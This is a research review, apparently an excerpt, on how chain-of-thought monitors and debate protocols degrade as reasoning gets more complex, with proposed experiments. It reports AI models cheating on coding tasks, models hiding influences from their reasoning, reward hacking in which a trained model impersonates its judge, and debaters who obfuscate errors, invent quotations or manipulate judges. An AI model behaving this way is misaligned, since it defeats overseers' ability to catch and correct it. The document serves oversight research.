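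| Level | What the model needs its reasoning for | Example: cheating on a coding task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task is simple, and the model copies the tests' expected answers into its program |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to reason to discover that it can't solve the task honestly, then cheats in the same simple way |
| 2 | Processing the factor | The option of cheating biases the reasoning in places, but no passage is about cheating |
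| 3.m | At least m forward passes in a row devoted mainly to the factor | The cheat is so intricate that the model has to plan it at length |

Each level includes the requirements of the one above it in the table. Dividing reasoning into just "necessary" and "unnecessary" would merge levels 1 to 3.m, although the model has to reason about the factor at length only at level 3.m.

The study uses one score for each of the two lowest levels. M₀ is TPR_mc applied to any factor, not only hints. M₁ is the same score, restricted to cases where the model would give the target answer less than 1% of the time without written reasoning. A low M₁ therefore can't be explained by a model deciding on its answer first and then justifying it.

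This restriction rules out most existing tests, because the model has to be unable to answer immediately, even by guessing. Bürger and colleagues adapted three datasets: thyroid cases with ten possible diagnoses, simulated patients with 48 possible conditions, and Olympic athletes from 14 sports. The model had to infer each athlete's sport from facts such as height, weight and country.

To find out whether a fact mattered, they removed the sentence containing it and compared how often the model was right with and without that sentence. In the main experiments, they sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version of a case. Like Guan and colleagues, they used some runs to select cases and others to score them.

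A judge model then labelled each fact in each chain as absent, mentioned or influential, and only "influential" counted as disclosure. Models often begin by repeating everything in the patient's record, so a monitor that only looked for the word "male" would count the patient's sex as disclosed even if the argument never used it. The judge agreed with the researchers' labels about 93–95% of the time.

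### Influences that models almost never mention

The clearest failures came from Qwen3-8B on the thyroid cases. Among correct diagnoses in which the model needed its reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either fact as a reason for its diagnosis, so both M₀ and M₁ were close to zero.

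On the simulated patients, the model also failed to disclose much of the influence of age and sex. Scores below 1 for family history of anaemia and for an athlete's host city were not statistically significant. Bürger and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B and two Gemma 4 models with up to 31 billion parameters, and found such failures across the four models.

On the simple hinted questions, Qwen3-8B could always give the hinted answer without reasoning, so M₁ was undefined. But two smaller models gave the hinted answer to some questions only after reasoning, and they still sometimes failed to disclose the hint on those questions. Some failures that researchers have attributed to rationalisation may therefore have another cause.

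A score near zero at level 1 still leaves open how the fact affects the answer. The model might use its reasoning to interpret the laboratory results, then take the patient's sex into account in a single step at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues:

1. Generated reasoning from a record that didn't give the patient's sex.
2. Stopped it at 20 points and made the model answer immediately each time.
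3. Found the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed.
4. Added the patient's sex to the record at that point, while keeping the model's stored activations for the reasoning unchanged.
5. Measured how much the probability of the correct diagnosis rose.

When the new fact was added at the end, the model had only one forward pass to use it. Compared with having the fact from the start, this produced about 7% of the effect for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore seems to require the reasoning itself, which puts these failures at level 2.

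When another version of the test kept the written words fixed but let the model recalculate its activations, the shares were about 8% and 22%. This suggests that most of the influence came from changes in what the model wrote, even though the cause almost never appeared in the text.

These percentages come from only 13 and 14 cases, all with the same diagnosis. The stopping point may also make them too low, because any single fact may be unlikely to change an answer the model has just settled on. Bürger and colleagues chose that point because the model hasn't finished the necessary work before it and may already be restating its conclusion after it.

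### How both findings can hold

To decode a coded hint, a model has to do arithmetic that serves no other purpose, so the steps stand out. But a patient's sex can affect a model's diagnosis without any step devoted to it.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information could influence a model's reasoning. A model keeps making small choices as it reasons, such as which possibility to consider next or how much weight to give a piece of evidence. Hidden information can push many of these choices in the same direction while each one still looks reasonable.

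The effect can be strong even when each judgement shifts only slightly. Suppose a model makes 11 close judgement calls and chooses the diagnosis that wins most of them. If each call is equally likely to favour either of two diagnoses, the model chooses each diagnosis half the time. If knowing the patient's sex raises the chance that each call favours one diagnosis to 55%, the model chooses that diagnosis 63% of the time. Knowing the patient's sex must then have influenced at least (63 − 50)/63, or 21%, of the answers giving that diagnosis, about as much as in the thyroid cases. Yet no step contains an error, so a monitor reading one chain of thought would have almost no evidence of the influence.

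This is one of three explanations that Bürger and colleagues consider. A model might also use a fact implicitly, for example by applying different normal ranges for men and women without mentioning it. Or it might reason about the fact in its activations and leave that reasoning out of the text. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and the remedy depends on which one is. A monitor with medical knowledge might notice that the model used a normal range for men, but a monitor can't recover reasoning that isn't in the text by getting better at reading it.

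Comparing many runs with and without a fact can reveal an influence that no single run shows. The researchers found these influences this way, but the experiments took about 5,000 hours of computing on high-end chips and covered only facts that the researchers had already thought to remove.

Bürger and colleagues hypothesise that monitoring will become reliable at level 3.m once m is large enough, because a model would then have to spend many steps in a row on the factor. They think the complex hints that Emmons and colleagues used were very likely at this level. But they haven't tested the hypothesis, and they say it may not hold if developers train a model against its monitor, if the model is good at controlling what it writes, or if its reasoning is illegible. A model could also process the factor over many tokens while writing about something else.

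How reassuring this is depends on the harm. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that nudges could cause some harmful behaviour but not support complex scheming. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) similarly treats written reasoning as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than a complete account of the model's thinking. On this view, a monitor has a good chance of catching an agent that plans a long cyberattack, but a much worse chance of catching a model that is slightly biased against some job applicants, because the bias needs no plan.

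The thyroid experiment used harmless facts and fairly small models, so it can't show how often dangerous behaviour would stay at the lower levels. To find out, researchers would need to measure how much reasoning the harmful part of a task requires, separately from the rest. They could practise on the box puzzle, a simple case in which one number sets how many boxes the model has to follow and another sets how many steps it takes to decode a clue to the final colour. Varying the two independently would show which determines whether the monitor detects the clue's influence.

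### Influence along a long chain

Even within a single chain of thought, some steps affect the answer more than others. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They corrupted one step of a correct solution, deleted the steps after it and compared the model's confidence with its confidence after the intact solution:

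loss = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

LD is the model's margin between the correct answer and the highest-scoring alternative, adjusted for how widely the model's scores usually vary. A loss of 100 means the margin disappeared, 0 means the corruption made no difference, and a negative number means the model became more confident in the correct answer.

The three tasks were matching brackets, drawing conclusions from made-up rules, and school maths. On maths, corruption removed 96–97% of the margin for Llama and DeepSeek models and 61% for Gemma-2-9B. On the made-up rules, the average loss was 84 for DeepSeek, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma. Gemma got 99% of these problems right, and corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the correct answer. It had probably worked out the answer from the question, so its written steps would have been a poor guide to how it reached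 that answer.

Ye and colleagues define the reasoning horizon as the step with the largest average loss. They report that it falls 70–85% of the way through a chain, and that later steps contribute little or do harm. Their figures don't support such a narrow range.

| Task | Steps | Horizon, Llama | Horizon, DeepSeek | Horizon, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
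| Made-up rules | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

The horizons range from 63% to 100% of the way through, and only three of the nine fall between 70% and 85%. For Llama and DeepSeek on the made-up rules, the last step was the most influential, so there was no decline to observe.

The method also makes it hard to compare steps. When the researchers corrupted step 3 of a 16-step solution, they also deleted the 13 steps after it, but when they corrupted step 15, they deleted only one. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss at a late step could mean either that the model doesn't rely on that step or that the earlier steps already gave it enough to answer.

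Jia and Mu let the model continue writing after the altered step and found that earlier changes misled it more often. The model followed an altered step to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time when the step came a quarter of the way through, 27.4% when it came halfway, and 22.5% when it came three-quarters of the way through. Part of the difference arises because more steps can build on an early error. The two experiments don't establish a general rule about which part of a long chain a monitor can safely skip.

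Neither experiment measured a monitor, and each task Ye and colleagues used had its own fixed number of steps. A degradation study could give the monitor box puzzles with 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, place the same clue early or late in the reasoning, and record whether the monitor finds it. The puzzles would need a larger ring of boxes so that long routes don't have shortcuts.

### Longer reasoning, smaller models and stronger monitors

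The broadest evidence about length comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations add a hint or make another change, then test whether the monitor can tell that it affected the answer. Some use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of two theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify which steps the model took. Others test whether it can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

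Monitorability generally rose as models reasoned for longer. Monitors that read the chain of thought also did much better than those given only actions and final answers. However, performance varied between tasks, and monitorability was very low on one test of whether a model was trying to please the user.

OpenAI also tested whether larger models are harder to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it may be able to leave more of its reasoning unwritten. But a smaller model may be worse at using written reasoning, which could make it no easier to monitor. The researchers trained a series of models whose initial training spanned a 100-fold range of computing power, then gave them all the same further training in maths, science and coding. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models at the same accuracy.

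In general, a small model that reasoned for longer could come close to the accuracy of a large model that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the drawbacks of choosing the small model a monitorability tax. Developers would need more computing power and might lose a little accuracy, and users might have to wait longer for answers.

Matching for accuracy makes this comparison more useful than simply testing a large model against a small one. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model was an outlier, so differences between training runs may explain some of the pattern. The accuracy tests also covered the same subjects as the training. A small model that matches a larger one on maths might do worse on an unfamiliar task, and the tax would then be much higher.

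Larger monitors also generally did better when the overseen model was GPT-5 Thinking, and reasoning monitors did better when they reasoned for longer. When the overseen model was o4-mini, monitors improved faster with extra reasoning if they could read the chain of thought than if they could see only actions and answers. This is encouraging for complex tasks, where a monitor may need time to check a long argument. But extra reasoning doesn't help if the text the monitor reads lacks the evidence, as seems to happen when a fact slightly influences a diagnosis.

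Asking the model a follow-up question can give the monitor more evidence. After the model had answered, OpenAI asked it questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the model's new chain of thought. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly at first, and asking repeatedly helped further. Showing the monitor only the model's reply helped less, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

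Two large training runs that rewarded models for solving problems caused no meaningful overall decline in monitorability. That finding predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI reports is less monitorable than its predecessor, so the finding can't be used to predict the effect of later training.

### Why length isn't complexity

OpenAI's result doesn't show that monitors do better as reasoning gets more complex, so it doesn't belong on a degradation curve. Raising a model's reasoning effort lets it write more about the same problem. The box puzzle, for example, has the same number of steps whether the model writes 200 tokens or 2,000.

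A longer chain of thought can raise a monitor's score without making complex reasoning easier to read, because it gives the model more chances to mention something. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of mentioning a hint in every 1,000 tokens. It will mention the hint in 10% of 1,000-token chains and 65% of 10,000-token chains. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that larger token budgets greatly increased how often models mentioned hints, up to 90% in some settings. They argue that many chains that researchers have labelled unfaithful are merely incomplete.

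Longer text also leads to more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of 1,000-token passages, it will flag about 10% of harmless 10,000-token chains. Scores that include only the cases the monitor catches wouldn't reflect this increase.

Other findings about length suggest the opposite. In Anthropic's experiments, chains that concealed a hint were substantially longer on average than those that disclosed it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that raising the maximum length of a model's answers during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29, although the model became slightly more accurate. When Wang and colleagues added hidden loops to a model, changes in length didn't explain the changes in monitorability.

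These findings needn't contradict OpenAI's, because the studies compare different things. OpenAI varied how much a model reasoned about the same tasks. Xiong and colleagues varied the length allowed in training, which changes the model itself. Anthropic's figure compares chains that may come from different questions, and harder questions usually produce longer reasoning. The following made-up disclosure rates show how differences in difficulty can reverse the result.

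| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 60% | 80% |
| Hard questions | 20% | 40% |

Longer reasoning raises disclosure by 20 points on both easy and hard questions. Suppose 90% of short chains come from easy questions and 90% of long chains from hard ones. The overall disclosure rate is 56% for short chains and 44% for long ones. A researcher who plotted disclosure against length would conclude that longer reasoning makes models disclose less, although the opposite is true for both kinds of question.

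To separate the effects of length and complexity, a study should test each level of difficulty at several levels of reasoning effort. For the box puzzle, that could mean 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps at low, medium and high effort, with the same clue each time. Comparing effort levels at a fixed number of steps gives the effect of length. Comparing numbers of steps at a fixed effort level doesn't fully isolate complexity, because models still tend to write more on harder puzzles. The researcher should therefore also compare chains of similar length. If disclosure still falls among those chains as the number of steps rises, extra text can't be the cause.

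## Measuring debate

A CoT monitor has to read a long chain of thought from beginning to end and notice what matters. A debate judge should not have to do this, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single point and the judge checks only that point.

### Why one step might be enough

Suppose Alice says that an eight-step route in the box puzzle ends at a red box, and Bob says it ends at a blue one. Alice has to name the box she reaches after four steps. If her final answer is wrong, she made a mistake either before that box or after it, and Bob says which. She then names the box in the middle of that half, and Bob again chooses a side. After three rounds they disagree about one step, such as whether box 7 leads to box 12, and the judge opens box 7.

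A route of 1,024 steps would need ten rounds, but the judge would still open only one box. This is why researchers expected debate to cope with complex reasoning. Suppose a claim rests on q sub-claims, each of those rests on q more, and so on for d levels. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that a judge who checked everything at the bottom would make q^d checks. With ten sub-claims per claim and three levels, that is 1,000 checks. In a debate that follows one disputed claim down through the levels, the judge makes only one.

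Irving and colleagues proved more generally that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They compare this to two Go experts settling who would win from a position by playing the game out, while the judge only checks the rules and counts the score. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of places the judge must check can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size.

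*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI, the critic, says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, which relies on a software library, and the disagreement then depends on which version of the library is installed. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

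The weak point is the assumption of perfect play, because Bob has to know which half of Alice's route contains the mistake. In the box puzzle he can follow the route himself, but in a harder problem he may know that her answer is wrong without knowing where the mistake is.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that quick tests show is not prime but that no one knows how to factor efficiently. The dishonest debater says the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent who could reliably identify a false one could factor the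 number.

Suppose a conclusion rests on 100 sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. A judge who checks one at random has a 1% chance of finding the false sub-claim, and would have to check 50 to have an even chance, which removes most of the benefit of debate. If the false sub-claim itself rests on 100 more, only one of which is false, the chance of finding the mistake by picking one sub-claim at random at each level falls to 1 in 10,000.

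The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can be just as long. A dishonest critic can claim that each step of a correct 100-step argument has a 1% chance of being wrong. If those chances were independent, the argument would have only a 37% chance of being right. To reject the critic's claim, the judge would need to be more than 99% sure of individual steps, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

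Length is less of a problem when a few mistakes don't overturn an argument's conclusion. Suppose a conclusion fails only when at least 20 of its 100 sub-claims are false. If the conclusion is wrong, checking ten sub-claims at random will find a false one about 90% of the time. Long arguments are hard to check when every step has to be right. A degradation study of debate should therefore record both the number of steps and the number of mistakes it takes to overturn the conclusion.

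One way around the problem is to make the debaters write out the complete argument, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The judge still checks very little, but the debaters' work grows with the length of the argument. In the programming example, the first AI would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to keep the shorter debates while removing the advantage of hiding a mistake. Their protocol has five steps:

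1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for whether they are true.
3. Alice chooses one sub-claim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach something a person can judge.
5. Alice gains if Bob's probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next, or disagree with the person's final judgement, and she has correctly predicted the direction of the error. Bob loses whatever she gains.

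If one of 100 sub-claims is false, Bob can give each a 99% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false, so the conclusion fails. Unless Alice knows which one is false, she will nearly always choose a true sub-claim, for which Bob's probability is off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't reliably beat, using computing power that depends on hers.

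Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument, so the proof that an honest Alice wins needs an extra condition, called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each sub-claim's answer has at most probability ε of being wrong.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If the mistakes are equally likely to fall on any of them, each study has a 25% chance of being wrong while the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all 100 of its sub-claims to be true has a ρ of 100, and a 1% doubt about each sub-claim can be enough to overturn it.

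If every workable argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safer mistake, because an honest Bob can still defeat a false claim whether or not the argument for it is stable. But debate could then fail to reward correct answers to the questions that need long, delicate reasoning.

The guarantee also weakens with depth. An honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. In the box puzzle, both halves of a route have to be right, so ρ is 2. The guaranteed reward is 1/16 for an eight-step route and 1/2,048 for a 1,024-step route. She may earn more, but a reward that small would be hard to distinguish from noise in training. Using fewer levels with more sub-claims at each doesn't easily solve this, because the bound on Bob's computing power grows exponentially with the number of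 sub-claims he has to assess together.

### What debate experiments vary

A judge may do worse because the question is harder, because the judge is weaker, or because the judge can't see the evidence. A debate has to help in a different way in each case. Debaters can help a judge who can't see a document by quoting from it, but this doesn't show that they can help the same judge check a difficult argument. When questions are harder, the debaters may not know the answer either.

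Early studies often hid the evidence from the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge saw a short story only through quotations that the debaters chose. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered a wider range of tasks and of ability gaps between judge and debaters. Debate generally beat consultancy, but where the judge could see all the evidence, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

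A few experiments control one of these factors directly. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* varies the judge's knowledge independently of the judge model's size. Most of the 2026 studies change the judge or the arguments but not the difficulty of the questions.

### A stronger judge

In their May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues let the judge see both the problem and the proposed solution. On 976 programming problems, Qwen3.5-122B wrote and criticised the solutions, and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B judged them. The researchers then had the larger model judge the same transcripts. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions.

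| What the judge read | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 0.140 to 0.033 with the larger judge because that judge was better at assessing a solution without a critic, not because debate got worse. If a study reports only this difference, readers could mistake a better judge for a failing protocol, so studies should report both scores.

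The flat debate scores probably reflect how much the judge relies on the critic. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), reports that the smaller judge's recall (its true positive rate) on the programming problems was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which may explain some of this difference, but the researchers think the judge often just approves the critic's view.

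If so, a degradation curve for debate may mostly measure the critic's accuracy, because the critic makes more mistakes as questions get harder and the judge repeats them. Plotting the critic's accuracy next to the judge's would show whether the judge adds anything.

Debate's advantage also depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the smaller judge's consultancy score rose to 0.774, which nearly halved the advantage. With the same prompt and the larger judge, the advantage was only 0.019 and no longer statistically significant.

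The follow-up added maths problems, and debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings overall. But one maths result shows why a study also needs a baseline in which the judge sees only the solution. With gpt-oss-120B as debater and gpt-oss-20B as judge, debate scored 0.746, consultancy 0.682 and the baseline 0.750. Debate beat consultancy because the consultant's explanations misled the judge, who would have done just as well without either.

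A reader of the follow-up objected that macro-F1 can favour debate because it penalises judges who give the same verdict too often. If 61% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts all of them is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38. On the programming problems with the larger Qwen debater, debate raised ordinary accuracy by 7.6 points and balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, by 14.3. Debate therefore did improve the judging, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the metric. For a degradation curve, balanced accuracy is a better choice than macro-F1, which, like F1, depends on the base rate.

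### A weaker judge and an extra round

In the May study, Elasky and colleagues tested existing models and found that rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts. An August study from Google DeepMind, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), instead used debate to train a model. It found that rebuttals can help when the judge is weak enough.

The model being trained, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote solutions to maths problems and acted as the critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times, and the share of votes for the solution was its reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

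When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to exploit its mistakes. Rewards rose while accuracy fell, and the model increasingly wrote comments that impersonated the judge. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. They compared three versions: the solution alone, the solution with a critique, and the solution with a critique and a rebuttal. The judge stayed most reliable with the rebuttal and least reliable with the solution alone, and the trained model's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the model was nearly as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge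 and only a critique. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, adding the rebuttal did not help.

The extra round made up for some of the judge's weakness, but the questions were no harder, so this result can't show that more rounds help with more complex reasoning. With the weakened judge, critics also invented quotations and made false claims in bold or capital letters, and the rebuttals became accusatory. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematical details, perhaps because each side could answer the other.

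Critics also needed a word limit. Without one, they wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake in enough depth. In a degradation study, a fixed word limit could lower the score on harder questions even if the critic had found the mistake. Each difficulty level is therefore worth testing with at least two limits.

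### Human judges

Debaters can also exploit the weaknesses of human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. Language models wrote 68 debates based on four stories. In 64 of them, one side argued manipulatively by relying on an early impression, adding length, using flawed logic or writing in jargon. That side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half.

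Manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges' accuracy would therefore be about 17 points higher when the honest side used it than when the dishonest side did. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Typical manipulative arguments may have a smaller effect than Liu and colleagues measured, because they kept only the manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way. They also never let both sides manipulate, which could happen if training rewarded each debater for winning. The two sides' manipulation might then cancel out, or make the whole debate less informative.

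Debate can still help people who start with mistaken beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. Each person chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that chance could easily explain.

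The evidence that accuracy improved is stronger than the evidence that it ended above chance. The five experiments averaged about 100 people each, too few to clearly distinguish the final accuracy of 57.6% from the 50% expected from guessing. When several people judged the same debate and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The results for AI judges were mixed. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. These judges already knew most of the answers, so the tests are weaker evidence of how debate works on questions too hard for the judge.

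In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI models work together, rather than as opponents, to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. This raised judge accuracy by 12.9% on average. The goal is the same as in Alice and Bob's search for the disputed step.

### Debate among equals

In some research called "debate", several models discuss a problem, revise their answers and vote, with the aim of solving it more accurately than any of them could alone. These experiments measure how well the group solves problems, and they have no weaker judge. Debate as an oversight tool has to help such a judge, who may be unable to solve the problem at all.

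*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied group problem-solving with logic puzzles. Each puzzle has four to nine characters, who may be knights (always tell the truth), knaves (always lie) or spies (can do either). The researchers made 300 puzzles of each size. In the standard set-up, three models discussed one character at a time and then voted on each character's role, with another model breaking ties.

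Accuracy fell as the puzzles got harder. This resembles a degradation curve for debate, but it can't show whether a weaker judge would have done worse, because the study didn't include one. The chance of guessing a whole solution also falls as the number of characters grows. If exactly one character is a spy, as in the study's example, there are 32 possible solutions with four characters and 2,304 with nine.

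The puzzles could still be useful for testing oversight. Two strong models could defend different solutions before a weaker judge, who would choose between them. A judge guessing at random would then be right 50% of the time at every puzzle size, and the researcher could check each argument against the known roles.

### Finding the real flaw

A judge can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers a way to detect this. Its five datasets cover medicine, maths, science, coding and Lojban, an artificial language. They contain long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with the specific errors. Researchers can therefore compare a critic's objections with the actual errors.

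Suppose judges reject 80 out of 100 flawed solutions on both easy and hard questions, but critics named the real error in 75 of those 80 cases on easy questions and only 40 on hard ones. Debate is then much worse at exposing errors on hard questions, even though the judges' score is the same. On those questions, the critics may just be raising more objections, or more persuasive ones, and they could use the same tactics against correct solutions.

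Annotations can also help to explain a falling score. Recchia and colleagues distinguish between judges finding it harder to assess the debate and debaters relying more on dubious arguments. The score is falling because of the judges if critics still name the real error but judges no longer accept it, and because of the debaters if critics start naming errors that don't exist.

The datasets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so they are not a ready-made set of tasks graded by difficulty alone. Researchers could build one by having experts rate the difficulty of questions within one subject, then test the same judge and debaters at each level.

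Accurate labels are particularly important for debate. Elasky and colleagues had language models review BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and the models flagged problems such as ambiguous instructions or faulty tests in 646 of them. In an earlier experiment on those tasks, judges had accepted 90% of the solutions labelled wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this mostly to the faulty tasks. If the harder tasks in a set have more of these faults, debate could appear to degrade even when it works.

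### An experiment on depth

Nobody appears to have plotted a judge's accuracy against the depth of the reasoning while holding the judge, the debaters and the available evidence constant. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov et al., 2026) addresses a closely related question and may come closest. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varies the judge's general ability rather than the depth of the reasoning.

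A larger version of the box puzzle would be enough for a first test. A ring of 128 boxes allows routes of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps without making the backward route shorter. At each length, the researcher writes solutions that name every box on the route and puts one wrong step at a random position in half of them. The wrong step should always change the colour of the final box.

A critic then argues that the solution is wrong, its author defends it, and the judge decides. Everyone uses a tool that opens one box at a time. The critic can open any number of boxes, but the judge can open only one, so the judge can't solve the puzzle alone. The number of rounds should grow with the logarithm of the route's length, as in the theory, while the word limit for each speech stays the same. The same judge should also see the solutions on their own and with consultancy.

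If debate works as intended, the judge should catch nearly all the wrong solutions at every length. The researcher can test obfuscation by allowing the critic to open only eight boxes. Each box checks one step, so the critic's chance of finding the mistake is 8/k on a route of k steps. A judge who rejects a solution only after seeing a real mistake would then catch the following shares of wrong solutions:

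| Steps | Critic can open every box | Critic can open eight boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 50% |
| 32 | 100% | 25% |
| 64 | 100% | 12.5% |

The researcher should record the step the critic challenges, the box the judge opens and the verdict. If the critic finds the mistake but the judge opens a different box, the debate has failed to direct the judge's attention to the mistake. If the judge opens the right box and still accepts the solution, simpler instructions or a stronger judge may help. The researcher should also report how often the judge rejects correct solutions.

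Further versions could change one condition at a time, by using a stronger judge or not letting the judge open any boxes. Splitting the 64 steps into eight separate routes of eight steps each would help distinguish the effect of depth from that of total work.

The experiment needs about 290 wrong solutions at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of mistakes caught. If each person judged only one debate, the four lengths would require about 1,160 people for the wrong solutions alone, more than twice as many as Carro and colleagues recruited. It would therefore make sense to start with AI judges and use people to check the lengths where the curve bends.

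## Fitting a curve and predicting frontier behaviour

After testing a tool on puzzles of up to eight steps, a researcher may want to predict how it would do at 64 steps, or with a model that doesn't exist yet. The prediction depends on which formula the researcher fits to the scores. Each formula is based on an assumption about why the tool fails, and formulas that fit the same scores almost perfectly can give very different predictions.

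### Four curve shapes

In the table, n is the level of complexity, such as the number of steps in the box puzzle.

| Shape | Formula for the score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Constant loss per step | rⁿ | Every step has the same chance of defeating the tool, and the tool never recovers |
| Decline to a chance floor | c + (1 − c)rⁿ | The same, but the tool guesses once it has lost track, and guessing scores c |
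| Logistic in log difficulty | 1 / (1 + (n/h)ˢ) | Doubling the difficulty always divides the odds of success by the same number |
| Sudden failure | a up to a threshold, then c | The tool works until the reasoning exceeds a fixed limit |

Constant loss suits a tool that must get every step right, such as an attribution method that traces credit back along a chain. It is the wrong choice if later steps are harder than earlier ones or if the tool can recover from a mistake.

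The floor depends on the metric. It is 0.5 for AUROC and for the accuracy of a judge who picks one of two answers, but a true positive rate can fall to zero. Researchers can usually work out the floor before fitting the curve, which leaves one fewer parameter to estimate.

The logistic curve is used to estimate no-CoT time horizons, where h is the 50% point and s is the steepness. It makes sense when problems have different breaking points spread around h. It also suits measures such as human solving time, which can range from seconds to days.

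A sudden failure can come from a limit such as the number of layers in a forward pass or the longest text a monitor can read. If the limit differs between puzzles, the average score falls gradually even though the tool fails abruptly on each one. Lengthening the same puzzle one step at a time would reveal the abrupt failure.

### Similar scores, different forecasts

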